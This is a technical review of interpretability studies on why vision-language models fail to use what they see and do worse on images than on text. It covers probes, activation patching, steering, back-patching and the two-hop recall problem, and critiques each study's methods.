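Here LN is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix, and $W_U[t]$ is the part of that matrix that gives the logit for token $t$. The set $T_{\text{visual}}$ holds up to six spellings of the colour in the picture, such as "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE", and $T_{\text{prior}}$ holds the same for the usual colour. In BLIP-2, counting six spellings instead of one raised the visual answer's rank among all tokens from about 170th to about third.

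The crossover is the layer at which the visual answer overtakes the prior. For colour, the average crossover came between 36% and 71% of the way through the decoder, depending on the model. A run counts as a success if the visual answer has the higher logit at the last layer. The seven smaller models succeeded in 2,820 of 3,451 runs, or 82%.

The best evidence about the other 18% comes from linear probes. The researchers measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. AUC was above 0.86 in all seven models a tenth of the way through the decoder, and at least 0.987 halfway through. At the early layer, the probes were about as confident on failures as on successes (0.961 and 0.958 in InternVL2, 0.521 and 0.517 in LLaVA-NeXT), as we would expect if the models failed to use what they saw. The researchers acknowledge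 that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test of whether the models encode the colour itself or something correlated with it. For instance, a recoloured photograph might contain traces of the editing.

They also measured encoding strength as the distance between the hidden states for the recoloured picture and those for the original. Within each model, the average distance for successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for failures. In six of the ten models, the difference could easily be chance. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B's result points to weaker perception in the failures, but that model had just 33 failures.

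The paper also reports that, across the seven smaller models, success rate had a correlation of 0.847 with the final logit gap (the visual answer's logit minus the prior's) and only 0.198 with encoding strength. Neither correlation is very informative. A run counts as a success when this gap is positive, so models with larger average gaps will almost always have more successes. Encoding strength is hard to compare between models because each has its own scale. The average distance was 179 in DeepSeek-Janus and 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT. And with seven models, a correlation of 0.198 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.83.

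The logit comparison may also misclassify some runs. By that measure, InternVL2 followed the picture 58% of the time, but in a later experiment on 293 of the same conflicts, its accuracy before any intervention was 83.6%. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the visual answer typically ranked between 69th and 559th among possible next tokens. Both models were probably about to start with another word, such as "The", so some runs counted as failures may have ended in the right answer.

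The size conflicts are less informative than the colour ones. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger, agreement with the original results was 48–54%, roughly chance. They suspect that the models were partly matching keywords rather than comparing sizes.

### Swapping the hidden states of two bananas

To test for causes, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used activation patching on 100 colour conflicts in each of nine models. They saved the hidden states from the run on the ordinary yellow banana and wrote them into the run on the blue one, at a single layer shortly before the crossover. Replacing the hidden state at only the last position switched 0–1% of answers from the picture's colour to the usual one, while replacing the hidden states at every position switched 60–84%. The researchers conclude that the layer causally affects the decision.

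However, replacing every position has to produce roughly this result, because each layer of these decoders computes only from the hidden states it receives. If a researcher overwrites all of them at layer 12, layers 13 to 32 simply repeat the yellow banana's run:

$$h_{12}^{\text{patched}} = h_{12}^{\text{yellow}} \text{ at every position} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{logits}^{\text{patched}} = \text{logits}^{\text{yellow}}$$

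The first answer token must then be the one the model gives for the yellow banana. The same would be true at any other layer, so the 60–84% figure isn't evidence that this layer has a special role. The figure is below 100% because some runs had already given the usual colour before patching and others ended in a third answer. The researchers also stress that no answer switched in the opposite direction in 900 tests, but they only inserted states from the ordinary picture.

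The comparison between image tokens and text tokens is more informative, because replacing only some positions does not guarantee the outcome. Replacing only the text tokens switched 0–2% of answers. Replacing only the image tokens switched 77 of 100 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 78 for the whole sequence, and in the three largest models it switched exactly as many as replacing the whole sequence. Just before the crossover, the colour that decides the answer is therefore still at the image positions, and later layers read it from there. This also explains why replacing the last position had little effect, since later layers could still read "blue" from the untouched image tokens. At the final layer, the last position would determine the answer, because the model takes its answer from that position.

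In Qwen2-VL-7B, by contrast, replacing the image tokens switched 57 answers, replacing the text tokens switched none, and replacing both switched 82. Some of the colour information had apparently reached the text positions by then, so either set of tokens could keep the answer at "blue".

The patching starts from correct answers and makes them wrong, so it shows where colour information is when a model succeeds but doesn't explain the failures. Explaining them would require the reverse, a change that corrects the answer in runs where the model called the blue banana yellow.

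The steering experiments come closer to this. The researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states for recoloured and ordinary pictures and added it at every position. Another version used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features from a large learned set. The researchers strengthened 50 features that were more active for recoloured pictures and weakened 50 that were more active for ordinary ones. Across three models, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The largest gain was in InternVL2, where steering corrected 14 of about 48 errors and made three correct answers wrong. These figures are for the best of five layers tried in each model, so they probably overstate the effect.

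The gains came mainly from early layers, and steering InternVL2 at its crossover added at most 0.3 points. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues infer that an intervention has to come before the decision forms. But strengthening the visual signal in early layers should also help a model whose perception is weak, so the gains fit both explanations. The added direction might also favour unusual colours whatever the picture shows.

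### Reading the encoder directly

Object colour is fairly easy for an encoder to capture. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tests harder properties by comparing VLMs with a direct readout of their own encoders. Each VLM joins one of four encoders, left unchanged, to the same language model, Vicuna. The encoders include CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

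In one of their six tasks, the first picture has a dot on part of an animal, such as its left leg, and the second has four lettered dots on a different animal. The VLM must give the letter of the dot on the matching part. For the direct readout, the researchers took the encoder's vector $v$ for the patch under each dot and chose the option most similar to the reference:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \frac{v_{\text{ref}} \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{\text{ref}} \rVert \, \lVert v_k \rVert}$$

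This needs no training. Of the six readouts, only the depth readout required training. The table gives accuracies for two of the encoders. Chance is 25% for the three point-matching tasks, 50% for depth and art style, and 25–33% for the 3D task.

| Task | DINOv2 readout | VLM with DINOv2 | CLIP readout | VLM with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
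| Match points across lighting or viewpoint | 81.9% | 17.0% | 53.2% | 18.1% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 17.1% |
| Judge which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Match art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 76.1% | 53.8% |
| Find the odd 3D object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 50.3% | 32.8% |

The VLMs did about as well with a blank picture as with the real one. Encoder quality hardly mattered either. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it did not come first on any.

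Fu and colleagues then looked for the point of failure. On the four tasks they checked, the readout still worked on hidden states from the projector and most decoder layers, so the information had not disappeared on the way. Adding learned prompt vectors, trained on 1,000 examples, helped only slightly. They also trained the encoder, the projector or the decoder on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time. Training the decoder helped most on most tasks, though it helped less on the 3D task.

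But the readout had an easier task than the VLM. The researchers specified which patches to compare and how to compare them, whereas the VLM had to find the dots, read their letters and work out what kind of match the question meant. The answer format also lowered the VLMs' accuracy somewhat. Several scored below chance on the point-matching tasks, and they tended to choose particular letters with or without a picture. Training the decoder reduced this bias, so some of the benefit of training may be unrelated to vision.

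A repair can also work somewhere other than where the fault was. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual features in three CLIP-based VLMs by blocking some of the self-attention, and the decoder could largely compensate. The decoder in the experiments of Fu and colleagues might likewise learn to compensate for a weak encoder. Still, a weak encoder can't explain why a VLM scores 17% on a task when its encoder's output supports 82%.

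### Attention to the right place

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied where VLMs attend in a picture, using a dataset in which people had drawn a box around the evidence for each answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early layers attended mostly to the question, while layers 16 to 26 concentrated on a few image patches, usually those with the evidence. In several model families, the deep layers attended more to the boxed region than to the rest of the picture even when the answer was wrong, which the researchers call "seeing but not believing".

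Attention to the right part of an image is only weak evidence that the model saw what was there. If a model reads a receipt total of $47.50 as $41.50, it may have attended to the total even though the encoder blurred a digit. The model may also get the information from other image tokens. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) used causal tracing in *Where To Look?* and found that the image tokens with a strong effect on the answer often lie outside the target region. This is not very surprising, because the encoder mixes information between patches.

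Liu and colleagues also darkened the parts of the picture that received little attention in the layers that best located the evidence, then asked the question again. Across eight models, average accuracy on four tasks that involve reading text in images rose by 3.6 to 11.1 points.

For four of these models, from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 families, a memory problem prevented the researchers from extracting attention maps, so they used those from Qwen2.5-VL instead. The largest gain, in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore shows that a model can benefit from another model's hint, but not that it had found the evidence itself. The Qwen and Gemma models gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, which suggests that they had located useful evidence without fully using it, although darkening the clutter may also have made the evidence easier to perceive.

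### What reinforcement learning changes

If models often fail to use what they see, training might improve their answers without improving their perception. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, looked for this effect in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to play four visual games and periodically asked it simple questions about game images. For FrozenLake, a game played on a grid map with holes to avoid, they asked how many holes there were.

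Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 points. In FrozenLake, the accuracy of a probe on the encoder's output stayed between 66% and 69% throughout training, while that of a probe halfway through the decoder rose from 81% to 92%. Before training, the model counted the holes correctly only 29% of the time, compared with 81% for the decoder probe. This gap is large, though some of it may be due to the probe, a small two-layer network trained on this question.

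The title is stronger than this evidence supports. The decoder gets all its information about the picture from the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained whatever the decoder probe used, even though the encoder probe couldn't extract it. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) makes the general point that differences in decodability between layers do not measure how much information the model has lost. Similarly, unchanged results from the encoder probe don't show that the encoder stayed the same. One could also describe the decoder's improved representation of the holes as better perception. Zhang, Liao and colleagues themselves cite Song and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning produced stronger visual representations than training on example answers.

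The claim about attention has more direct support. During training, the average attention to an image token rose from 0.340 to 0.358 times the average over all tokens, an increase of only 5%. To see whether more attention was enough to improve answers, the researchers left the model untrained and added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of image tokens in the later layers:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \lambda M\right)V$$

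Here $QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ gives the usual attention scores, $V$ holds the information at each position, and $M$ is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text. Adding the constant $\lambda$ to an image token's score multiplies its weight relative to a text token's by $e^\lambda$, about 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 1. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% in FrozenLake and by 1 to 3 points in the other games. When the researchers boosted the text tokens instead, accuracy in FrozenLake fell to 23.3%. The errors therefore arose partly because the decoder gave too little weight to information it already had.

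### Cues that are hard to read at any depth

Other failures begin earlier. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined pictures of different objects so that each visual cue showed a different object. Some images had one object on the left and another on the right, while others combined the coarse shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another. The researchers then trained linear probes at every layer of four recent VLMs to identify which of 16 objects each cue showed.

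| Conflicting cues | Best probe accuracy at any depth |
|---|---|
| Left and right, top and bottom, object and overlaid text | 96–99% |
| Foreground and background | 86% |
| Coarse shapes and fine detail | 72% |
| Amplitude and phase (two parts of an image's frequency pattern) | 62% |
| Red, green and blue channels | 49% |

Prompts worked for the same kinds of distinction as the probes did. When a prompt asked about the left half of the image, almost all answers named the object there. With the best prompts, only 54–76% of answers named the requested object for foreground and background, and 48–68% did for coarse shapes and fine detail.

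These results don't contradict the probes on blue bananas, because the colour-channel test requires separating three overlapping pictures rather than naming an object's colour. The researchers placed the brightness patterns of three photographs in the red, green and blue channels of one image. A weak cue isn't always a defect, since people chose the object in the amplitude cue only 2.6% of the time. All the probe results are well above the 6% expected from guessing, and a non-linear probe might find more.

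Gavrikov and colleagues then trained 32 extra vectors, inserted among the image patches in the encoder, and left the rest of the model unchanged. In the two models they tried, the vectors raised the share of answers that named the requested object to 97–99% for foreground and background and to 87–99% for coarse shapes and fine detail. The encoder could therefore pass on these cues, but normally does so poorly. The vectors also continue into the decoder, where they act like a prompt, so the encoder may not account for all of the improvement.

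One of the four models, Gemma-4-12B, has no separate encoder. Its language model receives barely processed image patches, from which probes could read only 14–30%. The cues became most readable around the language model's ninth layer, so a model like this has no clear boundary between seeing a cue and using it.

### What share of errors are failures of use?

Veikherman and colleagues used a probe to look for evidence of both the object and its attribute, such as its colour, material or shape, in the hidden states of models that had answered wrongly. They estimate that the models encoded this evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Allowing for mistakes by the probe, they put the shares at no less than 77.5% and 61.0%. Failures to encode the evidence could therefore still account for up to 39% of Qwen's errors.

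*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test of seeing, which gives a different impression. The researchers gave VLMs captions with a missing word. For a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, the caption was "Some women are playing __ on the beach." They also asked the models whether anyone was playing soccer, whether the women were, and whether the women were playing volleyball.

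They compared cases where a model kept its wrong text-based guess after receiving the picture with cases where it used the picture to correct the guess. When the wrong guess remained, four models still recognised the evidence for the right word 64–93% of the time, but they rejected the false alternative only 16–30% of the time. When they corrected the guess, they rejected the alternative 53–61% of the time. The right answer was "yes" to the questions about the evidence and "no" to the question about the alternative, so a bias towards "yes" could produce some of this pattern. That bias doesn't easily explain why the models rejected the alternative so much less often when they kept the wrong guess.

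When a model answered all the questions about the picture correctly, it also completed the caption correctly 90–98% of the time. By that standard of seeing, the model rarely failed to use what it saw, but if a successful probe is enough to count as seeing, most errors are failures of use.

The rules for classifying errors also matter. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) sorts wrong yes/no answers into three classes. An error in the direction of the model's usual bias counts as prior override, whether or not a middle layer favoured the right answer. Any other error counts as "encoded but disconnected" if a middle layer favoured the right answer, and as a perception failure if not. If a model missed the evidence and fell back on its usual answer, the error would therefore count as prior override rather than a perception failure.

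*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) has a related selection problem. It studies 83 cases, chosen because one model's answers barely changed when the picture did. Linear probes on the encoders of six models could tell the altered pictures from the originals 72–79% of the time, which shows that the encoders registered the changes. But because of how the cases were chosen, the large gap between the probes and the answers is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

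### Different properties fail at different points

When a model gets the colour of a familiar object wrong, the evidence suggests that it saw the colour but failed to use it. Even early layers of the decoder separate a blue banana from a yellow one, about equally well whether or not the model answers correctly.

Errors in counting and reading positions also seem to arise after the image is encoded. According to *Seen but Unsaid*, Pang and colleagues (2026) traced counting errors to the step that maps an internal quantity to a number word. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that probes could recover the coordinates of scatter plot points from the encoder, but the decoder often failed to use them. The decoder did better in InternVL3, whose encoder kept the information in a more localised form, so the failure lies partly in how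 well the encoder and decoder fit together.

The evidence is mixed on binding, the linking of each colour to the right shape. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, examined CLIP's encoder on its own. Given the phrase "a green square" and a picture of a red square and a green circle, CLIP responded to both shapes. They also found single neurons that responded to several features, such as circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of features that shared more neurons were harder to tell apart in CLIP's output, but the correlation was weak. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes later work that recovered the binding with a readout that first selected the relevant patches. A readout that averaged over all patches did poorly in cluttered pictures. Some apparent encoder failures may therefore come from the readout used to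 probe the encoder.

The encoder is responsible for a larger share of the errors on spatial relations and 3D shape. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* cites experiments by Alam and colleagues (2026), who changed how LLaVA's encoder learns and how the model represents the two dimensions of the image. Both changes improved spatial reasoning, but neither solved the problem. Fu and colleagues also point out that people outperform vision encoders at judging 3D shape, so a decoder that used everything in the encoder's output would still do worse than people.

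The balance between failing to see and failing to use what was seen also varies between models. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) subtracts each model's accuracy from the accuracy of a probe on its last layer, and the gap is smaller for Ovis2.5 than for the other models. A developer choosing between improving the encoder and improving the decoder's training would need to run such a test on their own model and task. *See, Think, Use* (2026) similarly concludes that whether extra computation at inference should go into perception or reasoning depends on the type of task.

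## Why do models do the same task less well on images than on text?

Most VLMs are better at counting how often "banana" appears in a list such as "book tree banana cup banana" than at counting the bananas in a picture. Researchers call this difference the modality gap. Part of it comes from failures to recognise what is in the picture. Work on the models' internals suggests that the gap also arises because image information may take a useful form only after the layers that would normally use it have run. The evidence for this second cause is strongest for older models recalling facts about things they have recognised.

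### Five tasks in two forms

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, created text and image versions of five tasks and tested three open VLMs on them. For counting, the text version was a list of seven objects, and the image version was a generated picture whose object counts the researchers checked by hand. Arithmetic problems were either typed text or black digits on a white background. For colour ordering, the models had to give the colour of an object at a certain position, such as third from the left, in a described or pictured row of four. For factual recall, they were given the name or a picture of a person or landmark and asked for a fact, such as the landmark's country. For the last task, they had to judge from a caption or a picture whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral.

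The table gives each model's accuracy on text, then on images.

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3%, 70.9% | 99.2%, 67.6% | 86.8%, 74.2% | 73.5%, 68.1% | 97.4%, 92.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3%, 66.1% | 25.7%, 22.7% | 77.4%, 80.6% | 83.4%, 45.0% | 98.3%, 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3%, 73.4% | 99.0%, 87.5% | 76.1%, 46.0% | 80.7%, 66.5% | 98.7%, 92.6% |

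Accuracy was higher on text than on images in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and 12.7 points higher on average across all 15. Pixtral counted and ordered colours better from images, so the gap isn't inevitable. The two versions also differ in more than format, because the model has to find and recognise the objects in a picture, whereas in a list they are already separated and named.

### Different components, similar jobs

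For each model, task and format, Nikankin and colleagues looked for a circuit. They counted each attention head and each single MLP neuron, at a particular position in the prompt, as a separate component. Patching so many components one by one would take too long, so the researchers estimated each one's effect from gradients, a shortcut called attribution patching. They then kept the highest-scoring components and measured the circuit's faithfulness:

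$$F = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}} - LD_{\text{ablated}}}{LD_{\text{full}} - LD_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $LD$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to a second prompt with different data. $LD_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model. For $LD_{\text{ablated}}$, the researchers replaced every component's output with its value from the second prompt, and for $LD_{\text{circuit}}$ they replaced only the outputs of components outside the circuit. If the three values are 4.0, 0.5 and 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. The researchers averaged faithfulness over many prompts and chose the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8. These circuits contained 1–20% of the components for text and 3–20% for images.

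They divided each circuit into three parts by position: the data (the image or the list), the query (the words of the question) and the answer (the last position). To compare a text circuit with an image circuit, they divided the number of components in both by the number in either, a ratio known as intersection over union (IoU). Since large circuits overlap by chance, they corrected for the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes:

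$$\text{normalised overlap} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

If each circuit contains 20% of the model's components, two random circuits of that size would share about 4% of all components and together cover 36%, giving an IoU of 0.11. A measured IoU of 0.20 would then give a normalised overlap of only 0.10.

On average, the text and image circuits shared 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the answer position. The low overlap at the query positions is the most surprising, because the question is almost the same in both versions. It would be fairer to compare the 18% with the overlap between two circuits found from different samples of the same prompts, which would also be below 100% because several sets of components can pass the same faithfulness test.

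Different components may still do the same job. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues swapped one part at a time between the image and text circuits. For example, they kept the data and answer parts of the image circuit, took the query part from the text circuit, and measured faithfulness on the image task. They scaled the results so that the original circuit scored 1 and a circuit with random components in the swapped part scored 0.

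Swapping the query or answer parts had little effect. Swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to about the random level, even though the researchers left each swapped component intact at every data position. The components that process the question and produce the answer therefore seem to be interchangeable between the two tasks, but those that process a list and a picture do not. This shows where the two computations differ, but the difference alone doesn't mean that the computation for images is worse.

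### Moving late image states to earlier layers

To find out why images do worse, Nikankin and colleagues compared the image tokens' hidden states with those of the words in the matching text at the same layer. The two became more similar with depth, but only slowly. By the time the similarity was high, later positions in the prompt had already taken most of what they would use from the image. The researchers reasoned that the model might do better if the more text-like states were available sooner, and tested this with a method called back-patching:

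1. Run the model on the picture and question, and save the image tokens' hidden states at a late layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run it again on the same input, and at an earlier layer, such as layer 15, overwrite the image tokens' hidden states with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the answer.

Back-patching, which requires no training, raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 points. The researchers estimate that this closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. Without Pixtral's gain of 17.8 points on sentiment, the average would be about 3.7. On factual recall, the three models gained only 0.3 to 2.4 points.

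These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each model and task and reported the best. In a 40-layer model, they searched about 400 pairs, each with up to three window sizes (the number of neighbouring layers patched together). They don't describe checking the best patch on a separate set of prompts. If a useless patch changed 10% of answers, as often for the better as for the worse, its net effect on the 245 sentiment images would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The best of many useless patches could therefore easily appear to gain 4 points.

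Chance could explain several of the smaller gains, though not Pixtral's 17.8 points. On 3,000 questions from VQA v2, back-patching added 3.2 to 4.6 points. The researchers searched for the best layers there too, but gains of this size on so many questions suggest a real effect.

Some of the benefit of back-patching might come from processing the input twice. A control that back-patched the text prompts produced smaller gains than image back-patching in about 79% of cases. This comparison covered all the layer pairs, so it doesn't depend on choosing the best one. But the models already scored 97–99% on most of the arithmetic and sentiment text prompts, which left little room for improvement. On factual recall, the text control did better than image back-patching for more than half of the layer pairs in Qwen2-VL and Gemma.

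In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) give a rival account of how image tokens develop. They argue that image tokens are already rich in meaning when they enter the decoder, because the encoder has processed them, while words acquire meaning over many layers. They cite Krojer and colleagues, who found that image tokens entering the decoder resemble the hidden states of words in later layers. If this account is right, image tokens and words compared at the same layer could become more similar in later layers even if the image tokens hardly changed, because the words' hidden states would be changing to resemble them.

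Their own main experiment is less convincing. In PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer model, they copied the image tokens' states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. The output barely changed, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) of 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to the text tokens. But copying the text states also overwrote the last position, where the answer forms, so it was bound to disrupt the output. Copying the image states may have had little effect because the model had already extracted the information from the image tokens by those later layers.

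### Recalling a fact about something in a picture

When a language model reads the name "Perito Moreno Glacier", MLPs in its early layers add facts about the glacier to the hidden states at the name. Attention heads in later layers then extract the fact that the question asks for. A VLM that receives a photograph instead must first identify the glacier. If it does so only in the middle layers, the early MLPs have already run and can no longer add those facts. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues call this the two-hop problem in *Too Late to Recall* (2025).

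The researchers tested 14 VLMs with questions about things pictured on Wikipedia. They discarded a question if the model couldn't first identify what the picture showed, so the remaining errors should reflect recall rather than recognition. They collected 1,000 valid questions per model and compared each model's answers with those of the language model it was built on, which received the name instead of the picture. Models trained on images from the start have no separate language model, so the researchers compared their answers with those the same models gave when they received the name.

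Eleven of the 14 models did worse on images than on text. The table shows seven models' accuracies, first when they answered directly and then when they were prompted to reason before answering.

| Model | Name, direct | Picture, direct | Name, reasoning | Picture, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
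| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether VLMs recalled facts in the same way as their language models. They added noise to the name or the image tokens and used attribution patching to find which layers mattered. In the language models, the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the last position stood out. Three LLaVA-style models given pictures used only the middle-to-late layers at the last position. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy with pictures, used both the early and the middle-to-late layers.

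The researchers then trained probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. The probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA-style models, but did well from the start in Gemma and Qwen. The two-hop account predicts this pattern. But the probes used hidden states averaged over the words of the question, so they only show when the object's identity reached those words. The image tokens may have carried it earlier.

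One of the two repairs supplied the missing output of the early MLPs. For each LLaVA-style model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the VLM got wrong and its language model got right. They ran the language model on the name, saved its early MLP outputs and inserted them into the VLM's early layers. This corrected an average of 35% of the errors. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching corrected 13%.

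The difference between 35% and 16% is weaker evidence than it looks. A picture has no position that corresponds to the name, so the researchers chose the position where the patch would move the VLM most towards the language model's answer, which was always correct in this sample. The MLP outputs also already contain facts about the object, so inserting them gives the VLM those facts and doesn't show that it could have retrieved them itself.

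The other repair was the reasoning prompt, which asked the VLM to describe the picture and identify what it showed before answering. Once the model writes the name, the name passes through the early layers like any other text. Accuracy on pictures rose by 12 points in Pixtral-12B and 15 in Pixtral-Large, compared with 4 points each for their language models. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, which the researchers attribute to less structured responses. The result fits the two-hop account, but reasoning may help with pictures in other ways.

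### Comparing the two accounts

According to both accounts, image information becomes useful too late. The two-hop account concerns facts stored in early MLPs. It doesn't explain why a model would miscount bananas, because counting them requires no stored fact. The circuit account covers all five tasks, but it explains less about what the late information would have been used for.

Venhoff and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B used the same places in the network for names and pictures, while Nikankin and colleagues found that it used mostly different components. Both findings can be true because Venhoff and colleagues compared whole attention and MLP blocks, while Nikankin and colleagues compared individual heads and neurons. Two circuits can use the same layers but different neurons within them.

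The size of the gap in factual recall also differs between studies. With pictures, Gemma-3-12B lost nothing in the two-hop study but 14 points in the circuit study, and Pixtral-12B lost 5 points in the two-hop study and 38 in the circuit study. One likely reason is that Venhoff and colleagues, in the two-hop study, discarded pictures that the model couldn't identify (about 24% of them for Pixtral-12B), while Nikankin and colleagues describe no such filter in the circuit study. The questions also differed, but much of the larger gaps probably arose because the models didn't recognise what was in the pictures.

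Tests of newer models suggest the same. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) tests four VLMs that reason before answering, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, on questions about things shown in pictures. Naming the thing in the question resolved 84.9% of the failures analysed. The paper concludes that the models had the knowledge but misrecognised the picture. On its own, this test can't distinguish failed recognition from late recognition, because a name in the question would fix both.

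*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced concepts in written questions with pictures. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points when one concept was replaced and by around 20 when several were. The loss was much smaller when the picture showed the written word instead of the thing itself. A picture of a word requires reading but not object recognition, so most of the loss came from difficulty recognising natural images.

*VISTA-Bench* (2026) finds that most VLMs do worse when a question appears as an image of text, though the size of the drop varies by model. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to models reasoning less when they receive text as an image. Training a model on images of text, paired with its own reasoning from the typed versions, raised its accuracy on images to match or exceed its accuracy on text. Closing at least this part of the gap therefore doesn't require a change in architecture.

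Late recognition may also affect whether a model answers from the text it is given or from memory. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) gave VLMs a passage with a false statement about a famous person, building or artwork, followed by the subject's name or picture and a question. The passage conflicted with the model's memory, whereas in the blue banana experiment the picture conflicted with the model's expectations. The test included only cases where the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact when there was no conflict. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory 2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83% if it showed a picture. The larger Gemma-3-27B answered from memory about 3% of the time with either a name or a picture.

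In three smaller models, the researchers traced the difference to the MLPs at the positions of the name or picture. Disabling early-to-middle MLPs there moved answers about pictures towards the passage, but had much less effect for names. When they stopped the name's tokens from attending to the passage, answers shifted strongly towards the model's memory, mostly through changes in the later MLPs. Attention to the passage apparently suppresses recall when the model is given a name, but mostly not when it is given a picture.

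Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the model recognises the picture too late for the suppression to work. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the two-hop study, where probes could identify pictured objects from the earliest layers in two of the same models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### How image information reaches the answer

Whether image information arrives too late depends on when the model reads it and from where. In 2025, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced its route through four LLaVA models using attention knockout. They blocked attention between two groups of positions in about nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer:

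$$\frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{normal}}} \times 100\%$$

A fall from 0.80 to 0.32, for instance, is a change of −60%. They used six types of question and only cases where the model was right. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, they found three steps:

- In roughly the first five layers, the question's tokens take in information from the whole image. Blocking this lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average, mostly because of patches outside the objects in question.
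- Around layer 10, they take in information about the relevant objects. Blocking this lowered the probability by about 21% on average for four of the question types, and by less for the other two.
- In the middle layers, the last position collects the result from the question's tokens. Blocking this lowered the probability by up to about 30%.

Blocking the last position from attending directly to the image had little effect. The logit lens showed the answer appearing in the middle layers, just after the image information had reached the question. Its first letter was initially lower-case, and later layers capitalised it.

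*ViCA* (2026) reports a similar division between layers. Preventing text from attending to the image in every layer reduced performance on nine benchmarks by 53.8%. Allowing this attention only in layers 0–1, 7–11 and 14 limited the loss to 6.5%.

Attention knockout can miss the route a model normally uses, however, because another may take over when that route is blocked. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, therefore also used activation patching, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B. They ran the model on one picture but replaced the hidden states of the question's tokens, at every layer, with those from a run on another picture. If the answer matched the second picture, the model must have been reading from the question's tokens, and if it matched the first, from the image tokens.

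| Task | Answers that followed the question's tokens, simple drawings | Answers that followed the question's tokens, natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

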